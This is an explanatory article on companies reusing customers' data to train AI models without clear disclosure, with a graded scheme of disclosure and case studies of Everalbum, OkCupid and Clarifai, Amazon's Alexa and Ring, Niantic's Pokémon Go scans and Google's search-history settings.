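# Undisclosed secondary uses of user data and trust in AI developers

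## What a secondary purpose is and when it counts as undisclosed

Companies that run consumer software hold large amounts of material that their customers have typed, said, photographed and uploaded. Artificial intelligence models are trained on examples, so a company can use this material to build a model that has little to do with the service its customers signed up for. Disputes over this practice have involved photo storage, dating sites, games and chatbots, and regulators in North America and Europe have ruled on some of them. Most of the disputes are about how much the new use differs from the original one and what the company told people before the new use began.

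The primary purpose of data is the use a person knowingly provides it for, such as storing a photo or getting an answer from a chatbot. A secondary purpose is any further use of the same data. The most important one here is training, which means using examples to adjust a model's internal numbers (its weights). Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller, more specific set of examples.

A woman leaving a clinic might use a voice-notes app to record a reminder to ring her sister about a test result. She wants the app to keep the recording, play it back and perhaps transcribe it, so those are the primary purposes. If the company uses her recording two years later, along with several million others, to train a speech-recognition model that it sells to call centres, that training is a secondary purpose because the app didn't need it to provide her reminder.

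Training a model on her note to improve the app's own transcription is a less clear case. Running an existing model over the note to produce text serves the purpose she had in mind. Adjusting the model's weights on it mostly serves other customers, so this use is also secondary, though it is a milder case than the call centres. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026), a proposed set of privacy settings for AI agents, makes a similar distinction. It lets an agent use data as far as the requested task needs and requires the user's express permission for anything more. It gives training, fine-tuning, improving and evaluating models their own category, separate from advertising and sale.

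### One recording, from the app to the model

The phone records the note and uploads it to the company's servers with the time and the account it belongs to. The servers keep the note so that she can play it back, and she would expect all of this.

The purpose changes when an engineer building the speech model selects the user's note, for example by searching the store for English recordings longer than ten seconds. The purpose changes even if the note never leaves the company's servers.

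Developers then filter the data to protect privacy and improve quality. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), OpenAI told Canadian regulators that for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind the early ChatGPT, it separated conversations from user accounts and used an outside company's tool to remove certain kinds of identifying information. The pipeline in the *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* (2026) filters for quality. It discards stretches without speech, cuts the rest into pieces, counts the speakers, compares two recognition systems' transcripts of each piece, and grades the results so that different stages of training can use data of different quality. Skipping such checks can make a model less accurate. *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer* (2026) reports that roughly 40,000 badly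 matched transcripts caused an early version to produce fluent but made-up sentences instead of transcribing the audio.

A voice recording is harder to anonymize than a line of text. Even after the note is unlinked from her account, it still contains her voice and the references to the sister and the test result. The pipeline in *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* (2026) stores speaker embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a voice, in the training records.

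Someone may then listen to the clinic note. Human reviewers correct transcripts and grade samples, and the Canadian regulators thought many ChatGPT users were probably unaware that human trainers might review their conversations. But the data can also be used without anyone reviewing it. *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* describes a pipeline that prepared millions of hours of audio and runs unattended once configured. At that scale, it is quite possible that no employee ever hears the clinic note or decides to use it in particular.

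Training on any one recording takes very little time. The model predicts the words, and the training program compares the prediction with the transcript and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It may repeat this several times for the same recording. When training ends, the company has a file of weights, which it can use to run the model on its own servers for paying customers or hand over. She can still delete the recording from her account, but doing so doesn't change the weights.

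### Why training differs from other reuse

Companies also reuse data for advertising and product statistics, and people object to that too, but training is much harder to undo. A company can drop a customer from an advertising list, but OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that "untraining" a language model is not currently feasible, because training adjusts billions of weights over repeated runs and the models do not store copies of what they learned from. When someone asks for deletion, OpenAI blocks the person's verified details from appearing in ChatGPT's answers and filters them out of future training runs.

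The point about copies holds for most training data but not all of it. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains that language models memorise some passages and not others. Some earlier estimates of the average share memorised range from 0.1% to 10% of sequences, each for particular models and ways of measuring.

Speech models keep traces of another kind. *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (Ok, Han and colleagues, 2026) trained a speech recogniser on recordings of 100 people and then tried to remove five of them. Before removal, a simple classifier using the model's internal activity scored 60.1% at recognising the five as people from the training set, even on recordings the model had never trained on. The score was 52.7%, close to chance, for a model trained without them. The new removal method lowered the score to 52.6%, and the model still transcribed the five well.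 After removal with two older methods, the model got almost every word wrong when any of the five spoke. The new method succeeded in this test, which used a small corpus of clean speech read aloud.

*SoK* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 works, reports less encouraging results for such methods in general. Exact removal usually means retraining from scratch without the record, which is often impractical. Many of the alternatives need less computation, but in the review's tests on images and text, small changes to the weights brought the forgotten material back. So "not feasible" is too strong for a small model in a laboratory, but probably about right for a commercial model trained on data from millions of people.

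A trained model is also easier to pass on than the data behind it. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) describe a hospital that trains a model to detect psychiatric illness from the voices of consenting patients. An insurer then obtains the model and runs it on people who call its telephone line. The insurer receives no patient records, and the people at risk are mostly the callers rather than the patients. The European rule of purpose limitation bars companies from using personal data in ways incompatible with the stated purpose, but Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that it does not cover the transfer of a model whose weights count as anonymous data.

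The final use may not exist yet when a model is trained. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) points out that models once needed labelled data for a set task, so a dataset of seizures had to go into a model for seizures. A general-purpose model can be trained on data from many sources before anyone has decided what it is for. The voice-notes company might not know who its customers will be when it trains its model.

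The user sees no sign that her data was used in a training run, because the app works exactly as it did before. She finds out only if the company or somebody else tells her. By contrast, an advertisement for something she has just mentioned would hint that her data had been used elsewhere.

### Four grades of disclosure

A use is undisclosed if the company did not tell users about it in a way that they would probably notice and understand before it began. What companies tell people falls into four grades, here from worst to best:

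1. Broken promise: the voice-notes company wrote on its sign-up page that it would never use recordings for anything but the user's own notes, and then trained the model on them.
2. Silence: the company never mentioned training, in its terms or anywhere else.
3. Small print: the terms let the company use recordings to develop new products, in a paragraph that few people read.
4. Announced choice: the company told users in the app, before it trained anything, what it planned to do, and let them refuse.

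A secondary use counts as undisclosed if the company promised not to make it, never mentioned it, or mentioned it only in small print. A broken promise is the worst of these because it misleads the people who took the trouble to read what the company said. Small print is arguable because the company did state the use, but Helen Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, gives good reasons for not treating it as real notice. Privacy policies are long and legalistic, and people either do not read them or do not understand them. Companies can also change them at will, so a careful user would have to read each one repeatedly. She doubts that shorter policies would help, because making a policy readable means leaving out details that matter. She calls this the transparency paradox.

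The level of disclosure can differ between users of the same product. Quebec's regulator, which took part in the Canadian investigation, found that OpenAI had properly informed ChatGPT users with an account or the mobile app, but not people on the free web version.

A secondary use that a company announces and lets people choose is not secret, but it can still surprise them. Much depends on the default. Under opt-in, the company uses the data only if the person agrees, while under opt-out it uses the data unless she refuses. Under opt-out, a user who dismisses a notice to get to her notes has let the company go ahead, and she may learn of it months later from a news story. The announcement may also cover notes she dictated long before the company mentioned training. In SiliconANGLE's *AI, user data and the asymmetry of understanding* (2026), Onur Alp Soner, who runs an analytics company,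 argues that updates arrive one after another with settings already switched on, and that companies see messages users sent for their own purposes as training data and future products. This is an opinion piece with no measurements, but its argument fits Nissenbaum's complaint that opt-out is a poor model of a deliberate decision.

### Why people object to uses that the terms allowed

The best-known explanation is contextual integrity, a theory Nissenbaum set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). It holds that information is subject to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it, and that moving it in a way that breaks those norms violates privacy. The norms cover who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what type it is and what constraints apply to its transfer. In Nissenbaum's example, patients accept that a doctor may share their details with a specialist,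 but would be shocked to learn that she had sold those details to a marketing company.

The clinic note fits the pattern. The woman spoke it into something like a private notebook, and the company, which had obtained the recording properly, then used it in another business. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) applies the theory to AI systems that remember their users, and concludes that an assessment of harm cannot end at the moment of collection. Under the theory, a flow that departs from the norms is suspect but not necessarily wrong. The second step is to judge whether it serves the aims of the setting or wider moral values. Training that improves the transcription of voice notes might pass this test, but the call-centre model would be harder to justify.

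Critics object that expectations shift and are hard to pin down. Diamantis (2025), in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, notes that Nissenbaum and others liken a search engine to a public library, where staff keep readers' requests confidential. Google would more likely describe its users as consumers of a service. He thinks both descriptions are accurate in a sense, and he sees nothing in the theory that would let a judge choose between them. The voice-notes company could likewise call its app a cloud service rather than a notebook. A company can also introduce a practice gradually until it becomes the norm, and Diamantis quotes Nissenbaum's concession that her framework seems to offer no buffer against "insidious shifts". Prégent (2025), in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, adds that there may be no settled norms for a very new technology to break.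 Prégent reports Nissenbaum's reply that rival theories do no better in such cases.

Dates therefore matter a good deal. The Canadian regulators found that training on users' chats fell outside reasonable expectations when OpenAI launched the models, as the practice was novel at the time. The same finding would probably be harder to make about a chatbot launched in 2026.

Some survey evidence also fits the theory poorly. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, asked 300 American ChatGPT users to rate 30 short scenarios each, in which their conversations went to some organisation or researcher for some purpose. If context governs, ratings should differ between a hospital and an insurance company, and between research and advertising. Neither recipient nor purpose made a detectable difference, and training future AI models scored about the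 same as the other purposes. Ratings did depend on whether the user had been told. Scenarios in which nobody had told the user scored about 4 points lower out of 100 than those in which someone had asked for consent in advance, while telling users without asking them scored about the same as asking. The effect is small, and ratings were low throughout, with an average of 37.6. Every scenario sent the conversations somewhere, so the experiment compared secondary purposes with one another and did not test how people see the move from the primary purpose to a secondary one.

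Contextual integrity seems more useful for describing what people are complaining about than for deciding which complaints are right.

### The developers' case for reuse

Developers have a serious argument for training on user data, because a model trained only on clean studio speech will serve people badly when they mumble, switch languages or dictate notes in the wind. Ok and colleagues note that developers of speech recognition now often fine-tune a large general model on a small set of recordings from the intended application, and that this works well where data is scarce, as in clinical settings. The Canadian regulators, who faulted OpenAI on many other points, accepted that using ChatGPT conversations was effective in improving the models' answers, and that the benefit was proportionate to the privacy risk remaining after safeguards. Three of the four offices objected that OpenAI should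 have obtained express consent.

Developers also argue that real use exposes failures that testers didn't think of, and that training on these failures and on real attempts at misuse makes models safer. This is plausible, but the regulators' finding concerned better answers and doesn't establish the size of any safety gain. Developers can sometimes find and fix a failure without training on the customer's data. For example, an engineer who learns from one transcript that the model mishears the names of medicines can pay volunteers to read those names aloud and train on the recordings.

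The argument supports reusing data much better than it supports not telling users about it. It does have some force on the choice of default, because a company that waits for people to opt in will probably get fewer recordings, from a less varied group of speakers, than one that leaves the setting on.

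## Photos, voice recordings and game scans that trained other models

The voice-notes app is invented, but companies have done similar things with real family photos, dating profiles, children's voices and street scenes. Five services illustrate the practice: the photo app Ever, the dating site OkCupid, Amazon's Alexa assistant, its Ring cameras and the game Pokémon Go. Most of the detail on the first four comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. The FTC settled with all the companies involved, so no trial tested its account, and none of them admitted breaking the law.

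### Ever: family albums and face recognition

Everalbum, a San Francisco company, ran an app called Ever that sorted people's photos and videos into albums and copied them to its servers, which freed up space on their phones. About 12 million people installed it, according to the FTC's *Complaint* against the company. In February 2017 Everalbum added a feature called Friends, which used face recognition to group pictures of the same person and let users attach a name such as "Mom". The company turned face recognition on for all mobile app users, who at first could not turn it off.

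In *Ever, the photo storage app, has a side business*, Solon and Farivar (2019) reported for NBC News that only one line in the privacy policy hinted at any further use of users' files: they "may be used to help improve and train our products and these technologies." From July 2018, however, Everalbum told readers of its help page that by turning on face recognition, they were giving the company permission to use the faces in their pictures. This was accurate in Illinois, Texas, Washington state and the European Union, where Everalbum had started asking users in a pop-up in May 2018. Everywhere else, the feature was on by default and users could not turn it off until April 2019.

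Roughly 300,000 people answered the pop-up, and about a quarter of them turned face recognition off. The FTC took this as a sign that consumers cared about the matter. The pop-up asked whether Ever should use face recognition to create albums of users and their friends, but did not mention training or other products.

Everalbum first ran Friends on publicly available technology but soon began to build its own. Between September 2017 and August 2019 it assembled four training datasets, each combining faces cut from users' photos with faces from public collections. Its scripts kept a face from a user's photo only if the picture was sharp, large enough and not a duplicate, the account was still active, and the person was tagged and appeared in enough other pictures. The name tags that users had added to find photos of people they knew therefore helped Everalbum select its training data.

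The company tested the models from the first two datasets and threw them away. It sent the third model to a US government institute that compares the accuracy of face-recognition systems. The fourth, from August 2019, went into the Ever app and the products of Paravision, the company's business arm, previously called Ever AI. Customers could use Paravision's products for security, access control and payments. To train the fourth model, Everalbum used only photos from people who had clicked "Yes" on the pop-up or turned the setting on. These account holders had agreed only to a photo-album feature. Everalbum did not ask the friends and relatives in their pictures, relying instead on a statement on its help page that turning the feature on meant everyone shown had approved.

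The FTC's chronology is hard to reconcile with what the company had told reporters, and the settlement did not resolve the discrepancy. The complaint connects only the August 2019 model to Paravision's services, but Ever's chief executive, Doug Aley, had told NBC News in spring 2019 that the commercial products already used what the system learned from users' photos.

Training on users' photos mainly benefited Everalbum's business arm. Aley said that he and other managers had realised a free photo app with a few paid extras "wasn't going to be a venture-scale business". After announcing its new focus on face recognition, the company raised $16 million at the end of 2017, more than half of all the investment it had received. It advertised a private collection of 13 billion photos and videos and pitched its technology to police forces and armies, but by May 2019 it had signed only private companies,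 including SoftBank Robotics, which makes a customer-service robot. Both Aley and the FTC said that Everalbum did not give its customers any of the users' pictures.

The wider public learned of this from the NBC News report. Most of the seven users whom Solon and Farivar interviewed had not known that Everalbum used their photos for training, and one, a photographer with pictures of her children in the app, deleted it. A week after the reporters first contacted Everalbum, the company added a sentence to its privacy policy saying some of its technology might be used in face recognition for business customers. Aley denied that the reporters' questions had prompted the change. He said the old policy had covered the practice and users had always been able to keep their photos out of training. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the FTC's allegation that most users could not turn off face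 recognition until that month.

Everalbum's disclosure was therefore mixed. The policy mentioned the training in the small print, in a line few people would have read and fewer would have connected with selling face recognition. The help page and the promise to delete photos fall in the worst grade, a broken promise. Everalbum had told customers that deactivating an account would permanently delete their pictures. About 36,000 people deactivated their accounts from January 2017 on, and until October 2019 the company kept everything they had uploaded.

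The FTC's case rested entirely on these two promises. Neither count accused Everalbum of deceiving people about training itself, but the remedy also covered the trained models. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 30 days to destroy the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts, and 90 days to destroy every model or algorithm it had developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from Ever's users. Before training face recognition on consumers' pictures again, the company would have to explain all the purposes somewhere other than a privacy policy or terms of use, and get express consent. The FTC finalized the settlement in 2021 by a 4–0 vote.

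JOLT Digest's *Everalbum, Inc* describes the case as the FTC's first to focus mainly on the misuse of facial recognition. In *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, Chopra (2021) welcomed the loss of the models as a "course correction", because earlier settlements had let Google and Facebook keep theirs. He regretted that Everalbum paid no penalty, and noted that the company had taken more care with people in the three states with biometric data laws. The third dataset supports his point, because Everalbum left out faces from users it believed lived in those states or in the European Union.

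The order seems to have done the business little lasting damage. Ever had already closed in 2020, which the company attributed to competition from Apple and Google (Weil, 2021). In its 2022 compliance report, Paravision told the FTC that it had filed the required statements of deletion and had not trained any product it sold on data from Ever's users. It said it now used public datasets, pictures of consenting employees, and images bought from suppliers whose contracts required them to get consent. It also described its technology as among the highest-ranked in the world. If the company's account is right, Paravision could do without Ever users' photos, though it still had the experience gained from building the deleted models.

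### OkCupid and Clarifai: photos passed to a company the founders had invested in

OkCupid's users post photos of themselves and describe their looks, personality and interests to find a partner. Four friends founded the site, and Match, which also owns Tinder and Hinge, bought it in 2011. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, OkCupid promised in its 2014 privacy policy to share personal information only with service providers, business partners and companies in the same group, or when the law required it. It also promised to tell users before sharing their information in any other case and to let them opt out.

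In September 2014 Matthew Zeiler, chief executive of the young AI company Clarifai, emailed OkCupid founder Maxwell Krohn to ask for photos. "We're collecting data now," he wrote, and OkCupid "must have a HUGE amount of awesome data for this". Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) quotes the email from court documents. Clarifai had no business relationship with OkCupid, but all of OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. One of them was still OkCupid's president, and another ran Match Group, LLC, a company in the same group.

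OkCupid gave Clarifai access to nearly three million photos, along with each user's demographic and location information. OkCupid's president and chief technology officer helped arrange the transfer. The companies had no contract, and OkCupid set no limits on what Clarifai could do with the data. Clarifai used it to train facial-recognition models.

OkCupid's managers gave Clarifai a large collection of their customers' photos showing faces. OkCupid itself apparently gained nothing, since Clarifai neither paid for the data nor did any work in return, but OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai and stood to gain if it did well. Their private stake makes the case unusual, since Everalbum reused its customers' photos to make money for the company itself.

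Users heard nothing about the transfer for almost five years, until The New York Times reported it in 2019. The FTC alleges that executives at Match and OkCupid knew the article was coming and prepared a statement that obscured what had happened. When users wrote in to ask, OkCupid replied that any suggestion that it had released their information to Clarifai was "false". The FTC says this reply was untrue.

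In 2020 the FTC demanded documents about the arrangement, and the companies withheld 136 of them, claiming legal privilege, according to Biometric Update. The FTC went to court in May 2022 to get them. Match then asked the judge to seal the file and let it argue under a pseudonym. The FTC eventually won, and it alleges that the companies tried to obstruct its investigation.

By then, a private lawsuit against Clarifai under Illinois's biometric privacy law had failed. The court found that it had no jurisdiction over the company because Clarifai had made sales to only two customers in Illinois, which brought in seven cents according to Privacy World (2022).

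On 30 March 2026 the FTC filed its complaint together with a settlement. OkCupid and Match paid no fine and did not admit or deny the allegations. Engadget's *OkCupid settles FTC case on alleged misuse of its users' personal data* quotes a spokesperson as saying the company settled to "resolve an issue from 2014 and move forward". The spokesperson added that the allegations did not reflect how OkCupid operates today.

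The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) "permanently" restrains the companies from misrepresenting their privacy practices, but a later clause ends the whole order 20 years after the court enters it, so in practice the ban lasts 20 years. The FTC's announcement calls the ban permanent, while The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* gives its length as 20 years.

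Most of the other duties are shorter:

- The companies must file one detailed compliance report, a year after the order takes effect.
- For ten years they must report changes in their corporate structure and give the order to directors and to the managers responsible for what users hear about privacy.
- For ten years they must also create records, such as complaints about privacy, and keep each one for five years.

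The ban is also limited to OkCupid and any dating service that succeeds it, so it doesn't cover the rest of Match's roughly 45 dating platforms.

Lawyers and journalists have read these terms differently. Biometric Update's *FTC order bars OkCupid from misleading users about biometric data sharing* calls them a lengthy compliance regime and says they could shape Match's privacy practices well beyond OkCupid. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026), a law firm's analysis, stresses that the order doesn't require a privacy programme or notice to the people affected, although many earlier orders required one or the other. Venable's reading is more convincing, because the order mainly forbids deceiving users, which was already illegal, and people whose photos went to Clarifai in 2014 will not be told.

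The order did not require anyone to delete anything either. Clarifai, which the FTC did not accuse of wrongdoing, certified to the agency on 7 April 2026 that it had deleted the data. On 16 April it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on the photos and had not shared the data with third parties. Trahan called this a step in the right direction but said the FTC should not have settled for less. An FTC spokesman dismissed the issue as "baseless" and accused Democrats of inventing it.

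Clarifai did not answer when Reuters asked how many models it had deleted and how long it had used them. Those details matter more than the deletion itself. The company sells technology that identifies people and estimates their age, race and gender, and it has had contracts with the US military. If the models were built soon after the transfer, they were probably obsolete by 2026 and Clarifai lost little by deleting them. An assurance that Clarifai kept the photos to itself also does not establish who used the models.

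As the FTC describes it, OkCupid broke a promise to its users, which makes this the clearest of the five cases. The FTC says OkCupid shared data with Clarifai, which was not among the recipients listed in its policy, and did not offer the opt-out it had promised.

### Alexa and Ring: children's voices and home video

Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, records what people say to it to answer them. More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, according to EPIC, a US privacy group. Security Magazine reported that Amazon described Alexa as "designed to protect your privacy" and assured parents that they could delete voice recordings and location data.

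The US government alleged in 2023 that Amazon kept children's recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked it to delete them, and that even then it did not always delete everything. Amazon also sometimes failed to tell customers that it had not deleted everything, according to the allegations in Fox Business' *Amazon agrees to $25M settlement over Alexa unlawfully storing children's voice recordings*. The complaint also alleged that Amazon used the retained data to improve Alexa's algorithm.

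Amazon denied breaking the law. According to ZDNET, it argued that children speak differently from adults and that it had kept the recordings to help Alexa understand them better. This is the most sympathetic version of the developers' case for reuse, because the improvement went into the same product and helped the same kind of user. It would be a reasonable argument for asking parents' permission, but it doesn't justify keeping a recording after a parent has asked for it to be deleted.

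Under the settlement, Amazon agreed to pay a $25 million civil penalty and to delete inactive child accounts and some voice and location data. The case rested partly on a law that protects children under 13 online. Samuel Levine, then head of consumer protection at the FTC, said the law did not let companies keep children's data forever for any reason, "and certainly not to train their algorithms."

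The FTC brought a separate case over Ring, Amazon's brand of doorbell and home cameras, which customers bought to see who was at the door or what was going on at home. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the FTC alleged that customers had not consented to Amazon employees accessing their videos or to the videos being used to train algorithms. Amazon disputed the FTC's claims in this case as well, but agreed to pay $5.8 million. The IAPP calls the payment a fine, while Claims Journal (2023) describes it as refunds to customers.

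Alexa falls into two grades. Training on recordings that parents had left in place was a fairly mild secondary use that they might have guessed at, but Amazon broke a promise by keeping and using recordings they had asked it to delete. Ring ranks no higher than the small-print grade if the FTC is right that customers had not consented. Ring is also the only one of the five cases where a main complaint was about people watching the material, which is an intrusion when a stranger watches video from inside someone's home, whether or not the video is used to train a model.

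### Pokémon Go: optional scans, delivery robots and drones

Pokémon Go, which Niantic released in 2016, shows virtual creatures on a phone as though they were standing in the street. Niantic later began offering in-game rewards to players who chose to film a statue or other landmark from several angles and upload the video. Popular Science's *‘Pokémon Go’ players unknowingly trained delivery robots with 30 billion images* dates the start of this to 2020, while Taylor (2026), in *Pokémon Go data trained AI that could assist military drones*, gives 2021.

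Niantic was open about mapping the world. A June 2020 article from the University of Sydney (2020) called the company's plan to scan the world in 3D dangerous. The article also described an earlier case of reuse, in which players of Ingress, Niantic's first game, photographed and uploaded millions of places of interest that became the basis for Pokémon Go.

The scans helped to train a system that works out a camera's location from its pictures. The system compares a robot's live pictures with a large store of images to calculate the robot's position and the direction it is facing. Satellite navigation is inaccurate between tall buildings, where the signal bounces around, so a robot relying on it may stop several feet from the right door.

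In 2025 Niantic sold its games to Scopely, a Saudi-owned company, for $3.5 billion. The mapping business became a separate company, Niantic Spatial, and kept the models. In March 2026 it announced a deal with Coco Robotics, which runs about 1,000 delivery robots in cities including Los Angeles, Chicago and Helsinki. Players who had filmed places such as fountains for rewards read in the news that their scans had helped robots deliver food.

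#### What players supplied

Many of the reports used the figure of 30 billion images. Popular Science attributed all of them to Pokémon Go players, as did the opening of Gioino's *Pokémon Go players built a 30-billion-photo map that's now training robots* (2026). But the company statements that Gioino quotes are more limited. A spokesperson said that Niantic Spatial had built its first positioning system from scans that users chose to take "in games", in the plural, and that "no single source defines the model". The system also draws on public datasets and, increasingly, on data from business customers.

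The units also varied. PocketGamer.biz's *Niantic says Pokémon Go data isn't training military drones* refers to a claim about 30 billion "pieces of location data", which is a different unit from scans or images. A scan is a short video. A 20-second video at 30 frames a second contains 600 images, so 50 million scans of that length would produce 30 billion images. Players could therefore have supplied most of the total, but the published figures do not establish that they did.

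Players made these scans by choosing to film a particular place and submit the result, not through ordinary play. The scans were probably worth more than their share of the total suggests. Brian McClendon, Niantic Spatial's chief technology officer, called player data "very high-quality ground training data" that helps the company use poorer images from elsewhere.

#### The dispute over drones

Niantic Spatial had announced another partnership in December 2025, with Vantor, a defence and intelligence company formerly called Maxar Intelligence. The companies planned to combine Niantic Spatial's ground-based positioning with Vantor's aircraft navigation software, so that drones and people could find their way where someone is jamming satellite signals. The partnership attracted wide attention only in June 2026, after the Dutch newspaper Trouw connected it with the players' scans. DroneXL (2026),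 a site that covers the drone industry, asked whether players would have agreed if anyone had explained what their footage might eventually be used for.

Niantic Spatial replied that players had opted in and submitted the scans voluntarily, under the terms of service and privacy policy that applied at the time. According to Novara Media's *Pokémon Go Scans May Have Been Used to Train US Military Drones* (2026), the company acknowledged that the scans were "one component" in training its own systems. It denied sharing any of them with Vantor and said it had received no data from the game since the sale. Vantor also said it had not received the scans.

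Niantic Spatial denied handing over players' videos, but its critics were worried about what the models had learned from them. A company can supply a model without supplying the data behind it, as with the hospital's voice model. Both companies told Taylor that the scans had helped to train Niantic's foundation models, the large general models on which it builds its products. Anything useful that Niantic Spatial brings to the partnership therefore probably comes partly from the players' scans.

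It is unclear how much Vantor's work relies on the players' scans. Android Authority found no direct link between them, though it thought an indirect influence quite possible. Both companies described the partnership as early-stage. The Decoder's *Pokémon Go data helped train AI now linked to military drones* and other reports mention a US Army contract worth up to $217 million. Vantor holds that contract, and the reports do not show that the players' scans had any part in it. The evidence supports saying that Pokémon Go players helped to train a model whose maker is now working with a defence company, but not that Pokémon Go trained military drones.

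Niantic's disclosure was the best of the five. It came close to offering an announced choice about scanning, because players knew that they were filming a place and sending the film to the company, and they could play without doing so. The company relies on the small print of its terms and privacy policy to defend the later uses. Tom Sulston of Digital Rights Watch, an Australian campaign group, told Taylor that most people do not read long legal documents before playing a video game. Even a player who read them in 2021 would have had to foresee a spin-off company and a defence partner, neither of which yet existed in its present form.

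Scanning in the game has stopped, and data no longer goes to Niantic Spatial. The models are still in use, and the company says customers in a range of industries rely on them.

### New businesses, old data and unfamiliar recipients

Two of the five services changed owners or business plans after people had supplied their data. Ever's managers decided that photo storage would not make enough money, and Niantic sold its games but kept its maps. A customer of a storage app in 2015 might reasonably have asked how a storage company would use her pictures, but she had no reason to ask how a seller of face recognition would use them.

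A change of business does not explain the other three cases. Match had owned OkCupid for about three years before the transfer, and the request came through the founders' private investments. Amazon wanted to improve its own products. A user who reread the terms only after a takeover would have missed all three.

Long storage made reuse easier, but it was more avoidable for Alexa than for Ever. Ever's customers wanted the company to keep their photos for years, so a limit on storage would have defeated the purpose of the app. Alexa doesn't need last year's recording of a child's question to answer today's, and deleting recordings sooner would have removed most of the problem. Ever also broke a promise by keeping photos after people had left, but its scripts excluded deactivated accounts from the training datasets, so a photo probably reached those datasets only if its owner was still a customer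 when the company compiled them.

Third parties that users had probably never heard of benefited from the data of OkCupid, Ever and Pokémon Go users. Only OkCupid handed over the pictures themselves. Everalbum and Niantic Spatial gave their customers and partners the use of systems trained on the data, so both could truthfully say that they had not passed on anyone's images. That reassures people who fear that strangers will see their photos, but it doesn't address the concerns of people who object to helping build face recognition or drone navigation.

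The penalties did not correspond to how much each company had disclosed. OkCupid broke its promise most clearly, yet it paid nothing and did not have to get the data or the models deleted. Everalbum had to delete its models, although its policy had at least mentioned training. Amazon agreed to pay $30.8 million over Alexa and Ring combined. The outcomes differed partly because the FTC had no power to fine OkCupid for a first deception of this kind, whereas the children's privacy law provides for penalties.

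Journalists brought three of the five cases to wide attention: NBC News with Ever, the New York Times with OkCupid and Trouw with the drone partnership. Rob Nicholls, a researcher at the University of Sydney, told Taylor that there were probably many more cases like Pokémon Go. He may well be right, since users see no sign of such training in the product itself, but the known cases are a poor basis for estimating how many reporters and regulators have missed.

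## Chats, searches and work files under changed terms

OkCupid's users found out about Clarifai from a newspaper, but people who use search engines and chatbots are more likely to hear about training from the company itself, in an email or a pop-up about new terms. The message may still be easy to miss, and refusing may mean giving up something useful.

Suppose the voice-notes company has never trained on customers' recordings and now wants to start. Several million people signed up under the old terms, so it rewrites the terms to allow training and sends everyone a notice. It also needs a setting for people who object, either a new one or an existing one extended to cover training, and it has to decide whether that setting is on or off by default. It may also set a deadline, after which customers must accept the new terms or stop using the app.

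These details determine how much choice customers have. If the company uses one setting to control both saved notes and training, a customer who objects to training also has to give up her saved notes. The company makes a retroactive change if it applies the new terms to recordings she made years ago under stricter ones, and the FTC has warned that such changes may be unfair or deceptive.

### Google: training tied to saved history

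Until 2026, a setting called Web & App Activity controlled whether Google saved what people did in Search, Maps and similar services. In May, Android Authority's *Google is giving you more control over search history and personalization* (2026) described a plan to replace it with separate settings for history and recommendations. The new history setting covers Search, Maps, Shopping, Flights, Hotels, Translate and News.

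According to Google's *Find & manage Search Services History*, the saved history lets people revisit old searches and helps Google choose recommendations and ads. Google also uses it to improve its services, including by training generative AI models. The history can contain typed questions, answers from Google's AI search mode, places viewed on the map, hotel bookings and voice recordings. If two people share a device, one person's history may include the other's searches.

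Google told users about the new settings in an email that began by offering "even more control over saved history and personalized recommendations". The email mentioned AI models once, in the middle of the third bullet point, after examples about photo searches and a song the user had heard. Smalley (2026) reported in *Google to stop blocking search history* that the subject line did not mention AI and that many recipients missed the email. Search Engine Roundtable also recorded notices on the search results page in June.

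Reporters disagree about what was new. Smalley writes that Google announced it would begin training on history from the seven services. Min (2026), in *Is Google using your searches to train its AI?*, describes an expansion to images, files and audio recordings. The email fits Min's version better. It presented saving media as the change and mentioned only in passing that Google also used the rest of the history for AI models, without giving a start date. Some people may therefore have learned that summer that Google had already been using their typed searches for AI models.

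Google switched on the new history setting, along with a setting called Save Media, for anyone who had Web & App Activity on. It thus treated an earlier decision about saved activity, or the lack of any decision, as permission to keep pictures and recordings and train on them.

A user could turn off Save Media by itself and lose only the saved images, files and recordings. But to keep typed searches out of training, she had to turn off the whole history. She could then no longer look back at new searches, get suggestions based on them or resume a conversation with the AI search mode later. Turning history off also affected only future activity. Google could still use earlier history, so a user who wanted to refuse completely had to delete that too. The help page does not distinguish between history from before the summer and history from after it.

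On 30 November Google gave way on the main point, announcing in *We're rolling out a new model training control for Search Services History* (2026) a setting that lets people opt out of training while keeping their Search, Maps and Shopping history. McNeal reports in *Google Search will let you opt out of AI training* (2026) that the opt-out will apply to future activity and reach users worldwide over the coming months. Smalley notes that Google named only three services, leaving it unclear whether the other four get the same protection, and that it did not explain the change or acknowledge the criticism. A class-action law firm had said in August that it was investigating Google over the training.

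Once the control is available, users should lose very little by refusing. It will be less helpful to people who refused earlier, because it will not restore history they deleted or never saved.

Google's summer email belongs in the small-print grade because someone who read only the opening and the first two bullet points would have taken it for a minor reorganization of settings. Google did write to people individually, and they could refuse, which most Ever users could not do for two years. The November control could count as an announced choice if Google tells its users about it as plainly as it did in the title of its blog post.

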